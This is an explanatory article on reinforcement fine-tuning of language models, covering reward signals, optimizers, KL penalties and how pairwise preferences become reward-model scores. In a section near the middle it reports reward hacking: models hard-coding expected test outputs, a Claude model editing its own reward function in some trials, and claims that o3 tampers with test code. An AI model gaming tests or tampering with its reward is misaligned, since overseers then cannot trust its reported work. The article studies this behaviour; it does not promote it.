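# Reward signals and optimizers in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

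## The parts of reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a prompt several times, a person or a program scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written demonstrations.

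Reinforcement fine-tuning differs from supervised fine-tuning in what the developer has to supply. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a demonstration of one good answer, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In reinforcement fine-tuning, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes it, the model writes the response and receives a single score for the whole of it. The developer needs a way to recognise better responses but doesn't have to write an ideal one. Low scores are also useful because they mark responses to avoid, which demonstrations don't do.

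Reinforcement fine-tuning requires choosing where the score comes from and how the algorithm uses it. The usual names for these methods tend to combine the two choices.

### The training loop

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408, and the model produces four responses:

- a terse correct one: "408."
- an explained correct one: "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the product is 408."
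- a polished wrong one: "Happy to help! Split 24 into 20 and 4. That gives 340 and 58, for a total of **398**."
- a refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with calculations."

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response and $\theta$ the model's weights. Each of the four responses is a *rollout*, one sample from the policy during training. The *reward signal* is whatever scores a rollout, and the score is the reward, $r(x,y)$. For now, the signal is a short program that extracts the final number from each response and compares it with 408, so the four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

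The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the *advantage*, the weight that a rollout carries in the update. It does this because a reward is only useful in comparison with others. If every response earned a 1, there would be no reason to favor any of them. The simplest baseline is the average reward of the batch. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, part of a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, implements it in one line of code. For the four responses, the average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. More elaborate algorithms compute this weight differently, and some rescale it.

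Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind that course, builds the whole family of algorithms on one shape of equation. For a complete response it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make response $y$ more likely. The size of the advantage $A$ scales the update, and its sign determines whether the update makes the response more or less likely. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the simpler algorithms apply the same advantage to every token. In the polished wrong answer, the correct step (17 × 20 is 340) gets the same penalty as the faulty one.

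The equation follows from a short calculation. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the reward of each possible response weighted by its probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

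The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a handful of rollouts gives an estimate of it. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the noise in this estimate. It does not change the average, because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. The calculation uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it, so a person, a test suite or a second neural network can supply it.

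After the update, the loop repeats with new prompts and samples from the updated policy. According to Lambert, a run often goes through thousands or millions of batches.

Over that many updates the policy can drift a long way from the model it started as. Many recipes therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for departing from it. The charge is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With the penalty included, and $\beta$ for its strength, the objective is

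$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, justifies the penalty on the grounds that learned rewards are imperfect. A policy that drifts too far may exploit the scorer's weaknesses instead of improving, which is commonly called *reward hacking*. Checking whether an answer equals 408 leaves less to exploit, and many recipes for training on mathematics drop the penalty. Lambert adds in *Lecture 5* of the course that the penalty is gradually returning for long tasks in which the model uses tools, where developers want it for stability.

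### The same loop with a different score

People can also judge the four responses in place of the program. They read the responses side by side and say which they prefer. A *reward model*, a network trained on such comparisons, then turns their preferences into scores. A rater in a hurry might rank the explained answer first, then the polished wrong one, the bare "408", and the refusal. The scores in the right half of this table are invented to match that ranking.

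| Response | Correctness reward | Advantage | Preference reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct | 1 | +0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Explained, correct | 1 | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Polished, wrong | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Both halves of the table use the same update rule and the same baseline of 0.5. But the update makes the terse correct answer more likely in the first half and slightly less likely in the second, while the wrong answer goes from less likely to more likely. Because the update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, it affects much more than this one multiplication. Repeating the first half over many thousands of prompts would probably produce a model that gets sums right but is under no particular pressure to explain them. Repeating the second half would favour a model that explains itself agreeably, but whose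 arithmetic is only as reliable as its raters' checking.

That comparison is a little unfair to the human raters. A careful rater would rank the explained answer first, the terse one second and the wrong one well below both, whereas the program cannot distinguish between the two correct answers. The program also gives the refusal and the confident error the same zero, so training on its scores gives the model no incentive to refuse rather than guess. Some raters would much prefer the refusal.

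### What a developer chooses

Four choices define a reinforcement fine-tuning run: the starting model, the prompts, the reward signal and the optimizer. Two runs show how far these can vary independently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which started from GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The prompts were about 31,000 customer requests to OpenAI, without human labels. The reward came from a model trained on contractors' rankings of outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the optimizer was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from February 2025, also used PPO, but it started from a base model and trained it on curated reasoning problems with simple rule-based rewards.

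Starting models and prompts get less attention than the other two parts, but they limit what the loop can do. The update can't reinforce a response that the model never samples, because that response never receives a score. Lambert's lecture notes mention several sources that suggest reinforcement learning for reasoning only became workable with base models from about 2024 onwards. A prompt's usefulness depends on its *pass rate*, the probability that one sampled response is marked correct. If the model always gets 17 × 24 right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same holds if it always fails. Several teams therefore sample responses in advance and keep only prompts with a pass rate between roughly 20% and 80%.

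"Optimizer" here means the reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, that turns rewards into a gradient. In most machine-learning software, the word means the numerical routine, commonly Adam, that applies the gradient to the weights. A training run that uses PPO or any of its alternatives will usually use Adam as well.

### What the names refer to

The abbreviations in common use do not all refer to the same one of these choices.

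| Name | Stands for | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | reinforcement learning from human feedback | a reward signal: human preferences, usually by way of a reward model |
| RLVR | reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | a reward signal: an automatic check of correctness |
| PPO | Proximal Policy Optimization | an optimizer |
| GRPO | Group Relative Policy Optimization | an optimizer |
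| REINFORCE | a contrived acronym for its own update rule | an optimizer, the simplest of the three |
| DPO | Direct Preference Optimization | a method that combines preference data with its own loss |

People often name only the reward signal or the optimizer when they mean both, because certain pairings are conventional. PPO became the default optimizer alongside RLHF. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* calls GRPO a natural default for RLVR, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes it as a standard choice there. But PPO is also used with other rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its usual applications as robotics, games and control, where most rewards don't depend on human judgments of text. Open-Reasoner-Zero uses PPO with rule-based rewards, where GRPO is the more conventional choice.

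DPO fits the table poorly. It takes gradient steps directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, so a developer has no obvious place to substitute the 408 check. The table also has no row for scores that come from another language model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF and RLVR as the two usual paradigms and proposes a third, RLLM, in which a language model reasons about several responses and then judges them against each other. In the table's terms, RLLM is a reward signal.

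### From Atari clips to mixed rewards

Researchers separated the reward signal from the optimizer before either was used on chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and fitted a reward function to their choices. They wrote that this reward could then be used with any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the domain, and they chose A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to general instruction-following with PPO, and their labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, the name RLVR dates from autumn 2024 and the work on Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute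 for AI. That recipe trained first on about a million preference pairs, then added a small reinforcement stage on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, made RLVR famous by using it at far larger scale, though its last stage combined correctness rewards on reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests. Later open models have also combined the two. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, was trained with RLVR in many environments and also with RLHF. Lambert calls the clean distinction between the two "pedagogical" and says it is rare in practice. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full recipes, so the detailed evidence for current practice comes mostly from open models.

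## What it means to separate the reward from the optimizer

Recipes such as DeepSeek-R1's can feed mixed rewards to one optimizer because the reward signal passes the optimizer a single number, $r(x,y)$. This suggests defining two parts of a training method as separate if a developer can replace either one without changing the other.

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, which are built on the update rule above, pass this substitution test. Replacing the 408 check with a reward model did not change the update rule, and if a developer replaces PPO with REINFORCE, the program still compares numbers with 408. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) train on an exact-match check of mathematical answers and remark that any reward model could take its place. DPO fails the test because it does not take a score as input.

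Passing the test doesn't show how much the reward and the optimizer each contribute to the trained model, which can depend on both.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

There is a mathematical argument for giving the reward signal most of the credit. It starts from the objective with the KL penalty, written out here for one prompt:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

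RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in the source of $r$, as Fan (2026) points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. Fan finds its maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

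Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every response, $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ must also be the same for every response. That makes sense: if one response had a higher reward net of the penalty than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the objective. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

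The optimal policy is the reference model with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique.

Suppose the reference model gives a good response probability 0.1 and a bad one 0.9, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the good response gets weight $0.1\times e\approx 0.27$ against 0.9 for the bad one, so its optimal probability is about 0.23. With $\beta=0.2$, the multiplier is $e^5\approx 148$, and the optimal probability is about 0.94. The KL penalty keeps the probability low at $\beta=1$. A policy that always gave the good response would get a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$, for a total of −1.3. The optimum scores 0.16, and the unchanged reference model scores 0.10.

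| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Good response starts at 0.1 | Good response starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.000003 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.00015 |
| 0.05 | more than 0.9999 | 0.998 |

Under this formula, a response that the reference model never gives keeps probability zero whatever its reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so the terse and the explained "408" stay in their original proportion at any $\beta$ above zero. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer who switches to a reward model with a wider range of scores also weakens the penalty, even if $\beta$ stays the same.

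No optimizer appears anywhere in the formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take this as the main lesson. They treat the reference model as a prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence that updates it, and they show that maximizing the objective amounts to minimizing the distance to $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

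On this view, a developer first chooses a target distribution and then approximates it. The target may not capture what people want, and, separately, training may not get close to the target. Reinforcement learning is only one way to do the second step. Fan describes another, reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer samples responses from the reference model and trains the policy to imitate them, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$.

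### From the optimum to the division of labour

It is tempting to draw a general conclusion from the formula:

1. The reward signal, the reference model and $\beta$ fix the optimum.
2. A sound optimizer approaches that optimum.
3. So the signal decides where training leads, and the optimizer decides only how fast it gets there.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe the first two steps similarly. They say the objective defines the target and PPO is a practical algorithm for approximately solving it. Each step holds under conditions that real training runs often violate.

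Step 1 is mathematically correct when $\beta$ is above zero. Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues explain, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it among several if they tie. Ties are common under a correctness reward. A model that always answers "408." and a model that always explains the multiplication are both optimal, so which one the developer gets depends on the starting model and the path of the updates. This isn't rare, since many mathematics recipes drop the penalty.

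The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. In that case, the training method matters even at convergence, because methods differ in how they measure closeness to $\pi^*$. Reinforcement learning averages the mismatch over the policy's own responses, while reward-weighted fine-tuning averages it over responses from $\pi^*$. Both measures are zero at $\pi^*$, but if the network can't represent it, minimizing them can produce different policies.

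Real runs stop early, which is a problem for step 2. This would hardly matter in the example with two responses, because the policy is a single number and every optimizer has to move it along the same line. With three or more responses, two optimizers can take different routes to the same optimum, so a developer who stops both halfway gets two different models.

A more serious problem is that the optimizer receives rewards only for responses that the policy samples. In the bottom right cell of the table, the optimum gives 99.8% of the probability to a response whose initial probability is one in a million. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a run would have to visit that prompt about 62,500 times, on average, to sample the response once, so hardly any run would find the optimum. Fan's experiments on Qwen3, a family of open models, also suggest that training depends on which responses the policy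 can sample. Given equal budgets and equally fine-grained signals, different training methods made nearly identical updates when the starting model already covered the good responses, but their updates diverged when that coverage got worse.

Some optimizers also have a different optimum. GRPO rescales its advantages and computes its penalty in an unusual way, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the policy GRPO converges to doesn't follow the exponential formula.

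Holding the reward fixed and varying the rest tests the conclusion in step 3 directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. For each training recipe, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate on held-out prompts as computation grew. One parameter of the curve gives the maximum pass rate that the recipe approaches, and others describe how quickly the pass rate rises.

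Several choices behaved as the argument predicts. Three ways of normalizing advantages performed similarly, and a more efficient way of overlapping sampling with training reached about the same ceiling sooner. But replacing the loss function of DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, with either of two newer ones raised the ceiling by a large margin. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, a software fix that is part of neither the signal nor the optimizer's design, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. These ceilings are extrapolated from fitted curves, and the runs had no KL penalty, so the results don't test the formula itself, but they are evidence against the idea that the optimizer affects only speed. Some models even improve when trained on random rewards, which favour no response and therefore have the reference model as their optimum.

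A weaker claim still holds. The reward signal determines which responses training pushes towards, and the rest of the recipe strongly affects how far the policy gets and which of the acceptable responses it ends up giving.

### Is the KL penalty part of the reward?

Some components of a training run don't obviously belong to either side. The KL penalty is the most awkward of them, because the algebra allows a developer to fold it into the reward. Korbak and colleagues define a new reward,

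$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the expected value of $r'$ equals the original objective. But $r'$ depends on the policy's current weights. The 408 check gives a response the same score on the first day of training as on the last, while $r'$ shifts with every update. A developer can also change the reward model and keep the penalty, or change the optimizer and keep the penalty. By the substitution test it is a separate part, which belongs with the reference model and $\beta$ in the statement of the objective.

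Training software, though, has to specify where the penalty is applied. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward model's score is usually applied at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. RLHF with PPO adds the penalty to the reward, whereas GRPO popularized adding it to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates. Shah and colleagues show that these placements aren't interchangeable.

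The penalty's gradient has two parts. One comes from the change in the log-ratio of a given response, and the other from the change in which responses the policy produces. Differentiating a penalty inside the loss captures only the first part. If the developer estimates the penalty with the plain log-ratio, this part averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the update, so the penalty only adds noise.

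Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with the penalty in different places. With the plain log-ratio in the loss, training became unstable at several values of $\beta$. With the same estimate in the reward, the gradient was correct on average and training was stable. GRPO puts a less noisy estimate in the loss, which also trained stably, although its gradient doesn't match the stated objective. Moving that estimate to the reward made training collapse. The placements with correct gradients led to better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. So two runs with the same stated objective and the same $\beta$ can still apply different penalties.

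### Length penalties and prompts

A length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token is easier to classify. It is part of the reward signal, because it depends only on the response and the developer can add or remove it without changing the optimizer. It also moves the optimum. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per token and the explained answer to 17 × 24 is 25 tokens longer than the terse one. At $\beta=0.2$, the penalty multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the explained answer rather than the terse one by $e^{-1.25}$, or about 0.29.

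Developers also control length without changing the score. Khatri and colleagues interrupt overlong reasoning by inserting a phrase that makes the model stop and answer, which changes how the system generates rollouts. Other recipes change how the loss is averaged over tokens, which is a choice about the optimizer. The phrase "we controlled for length" could therefore refer to a change in the score, the rollouts, or the optimizer.

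Prompts are part of neither the reward nor the optimizer. Because a real network shares its weights across prompts, adding new prompts can change the optimum on the old ones. This wouldn't happen with an idealized policy that could treat every prompt separately.

Some methods known as optimizers also include rules for choosing prompts. DAPO discards prompts on which all the rollouts pass or all fail, and it also changes GRPO's loss. An experiment comparing DAPO with GRPO therefore varies both the data and the optimizer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, warn that "optimizer visibility is not causal isolation", meaning that the named algorithm is the most conspicuous difference between two recipes but may not explain the gain.

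### Whether the trained model aims at reward

The discussion so far covers which responses become more likely, not whether the trained model itself tries to obtain reward. The phrase "the model maximizes reward" confuses the two. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect policy-gradient training to produce models that pursue reward for its own sake. The update rule supports part of this argument, because the reward only scales the gradient, and in the 408 example the model never receives the reward as an input. Training strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded answer, which could be a method for multiplying that doesn't represent reward at all.

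The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that the simplicity of the training algorithm doesn't limit what the trained network can compute. His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If REINFORCE trains a network that has no inputs, the network learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. If the same algorithm trains a network that has memory and receives the history of its rewards, that network learns to switch levers after a few failures, and does so even with its weights frozen. The second network does track reward, although it was trained with the kind of algorithm that Turner's essay was about.

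Gwern's example refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce a reward-seeker. It doesn't show that language models become reward-seekers, since the second network needed rewards among its inputs and an environment in which following them led to more reward. We can't tell from the training algorithm alone whether a language model will become a reward-seeker.

In a follow-up post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner separates two behaviours that are both called reward hacking. A model that writes the expected test outputs into its code, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to score well. A model that pursues reward for its own sake would, for example, leave a task undone to get a higher score rather than finish it and get no score. Turner thinks almost all observed cases are of the first kind. He cites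 an Anthropic experiment that nudged a Claude model towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That result is reassuring about tampering but less informative about motives. Turner says that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that written reasoning that mentions reward doesn't establish which motive produced the behaviour. He also withdraws one of his 2022 arguments, which assumed that a model early in training would have no concept of reward and so no reward-seeking thoughts to reinforce. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

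Some replies to the post go further. One commenter thinks that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to the user's intention, and that this includes tampering with test code. Another finds it quite plausible that models will come to care about the literal reward, much as people take drugs.

The dispute matters most after training ends. *Two Notions of a Goal*, another essay on the question, notes that a model with a training cut-off no longer learns from feedback once it is deployed and only chooses actions. Its behaviour then depends on what training left in the weights. A model that learned to multiply and a model that learned to satisfy the checker would both answer 408. They would give different answers to a problem where the checker's reference answer is wrong and the second model has some way of knowing it.

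## Pairwise human preferences as a reward signal

The substitution test treats the reward signal as a source of numbers, but people who judge a model's responses usually pick the better of two rather than score each one. A reward model turns many such choices into the score $r(x,y)$ that the optimizer receives. This conversion relies on assumptions about how people choose, which affect what the policy learns.

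### From a choice to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun use one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, as an example. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting training example consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

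To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

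The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

summed over all comparisons. Take the scores 2 and 1 again. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31, and if the annotator chose B, it is 1.31. Either way, a gradient step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice, so it is 0.27 when the annotator chose A and 0.73 when the annotator chose B. With many annotators, these pushes cancel out when 73% of them choose A. The gap between two scores therefore settles where the predicted split matches the observed one, at least if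 the model is free to score each response separately.

After that, the reward model scores the policy's rollouts in place of the annotators. It has to score responses to prompts that nobody labelled. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model also has to stand in for users who weren't among the annotators.

### Scores have no common zero

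Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12 and 11. The gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%, so comparison data can't distinguish the two pairs of scores. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A poem that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily a better response than an answer about tax that scores 3.

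This doesn't change the optimal policy, since adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels out of the formula for $\pi^*$. But it can make training noisier. Suppose a batch contains two responses to one prompt, with scores of 12 and 11, and two responses to another, with scores of 2 and 1. The batch average is 6.5, so the advantages are +5.5, +4.5, −4.5 and −5.5. The update reinforces the worse response to the first prompt and discourages the better response to the second. These errors average out over many batches. An optimizer that computes a separate baseline for each prompt avoids them. In this example, it would give each pair advantages of +0.5 and −0.5.

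The gap between two scores is easier to interpret than the zero, but it also depends on the annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which each annotator has a reliability parameter that multiplies the score difference. Scores of 2 and 1 with a reliability of 1 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0.5 with a reliability of 2. If a developer fits the ordinary model without this parameter, careless labelling looks like a smaller difference in quality. The smaller reward differences make the KL penalty relatively stronger.

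### Reasons, strength and cycles

The preferred answer about South Africa names a different president than the rejected one, is longer, admits that it may be out of date and suggests a way to check. The label doesn't record which of these differences the annotator liked. The reward model needs other comparisons to learn which ones matter, and if annotators tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, it learns to reward length and flattery too.

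The label also doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred one response. The Bradley-Terry model infers strength of preference from how much annotators disagree, which can be misleading. If all of the annotators find response A very slightly better than B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, and only regularization or the limits of the network stop that growth. If six out of ten slightly prefer A and the other four think it is dangerous, the fitted gap is about 0.4 in A's favour.

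Developers could collect more information than which of two responses an annotator prefers. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes MMPO, a method that gives strong and weak preferences different training targets. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the time an annotator takes to decide may indicate how strong the preference is. They also report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views, but that two can under mild conditions.

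Group preferences can also be cyclic. If three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can rank the preferred response higher in all three pairs. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, and with a KL penalty the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions. Nash learning from human feedback uses the pairwise probabilities directly. Without a KL penalty, it looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy, which in this example means giving each response a third of the time.

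### Pooling annotators amounts to a Borda count

Human raters often disagree in real data. Song notes that agreement is often too low on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a reward model can learn. The standard loss treats such disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the reward model learns when the disagreement isn't noise. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which labelling instructions they followed.

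The reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Here, a response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

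Suppose a user wants help answering an unreasonable email, and five annotators compare a blunt reply, a diplomatic one and an evasive one. Three rank them in that order. The other two rank the diplomatic reply first, the evasive one second and the blunt one last.

| Reply | Against blunt | Against diplomatic | Against evasive | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
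| Diplomatic | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers the blunt reply to each of the others, but the diplomatic reply gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer the diplomatic reply to the blunt one, but only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the majority's favourite among the known weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda. One could defend the result, because nobody ranks the diplomatic reply last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability and mention the old complaint that it rewards blandness.

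The result also depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. Without the evasive reply, the blunt one would win 60–40 and get the higher score. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of near-copies in the comparison set can change the scores. Data cleaning can also change the result. Many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, the blunt reply wins both of its contests and moves to the top.

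Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the three who like the blunt reply claim to prefer the evasive one to the diplomatic one, the diplomatic reply's average win rate falls to 40% and the blunt reply gets the highest score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about minorities with a lot at stake. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a minor nuisance, losing 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 50 units each. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of +9.2, but most users vote against it, so the reward model scores it lower. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, the average would be −0.6 and the votes would be exactly the same. No algorithm given only the votes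 can distinguish these two cases, and they prove a general version of this result. The ranking does match average benefit in some milder cases, for example when the hidden differences add the same kind of independent noise to every response. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, so average benefit isn't obviously the right target either.

A simulation in the paper shows how large the distortion can be. The options were numbers between 0 and 1, and each option's average benefit equalled its number. For options above 0.8, half of the simulated annotators got twice that benefit and the other half got none. The Borda count ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4, because half of the annotators place 0.9 near the bottom. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

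The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every response independently. Real reward models share weights between responses, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so a fit that does better on other pairs may get the unanimous pair wrong.

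Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number, so developers can at least see where annotators disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two sets were combined.

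### Accurate reward models can teach slowly

Developers usually evaluate reward models by their *accuracy*, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly.

The reason is that advantages depend on the gaps between scores as well as their order. In the 17 × 24 example, the invented preference scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0 gave advantages between −0.5 and +0.5. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 rank the four responses identically, but their advantages lie between −0.015 and +0.015. A reward model can give nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, and widely different scores only to responses the policy almost never writes. Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the *reward variance*, the variance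 of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. The theorem applies both to the reward model's score and to the quality that people actually care about. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The proof adds that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

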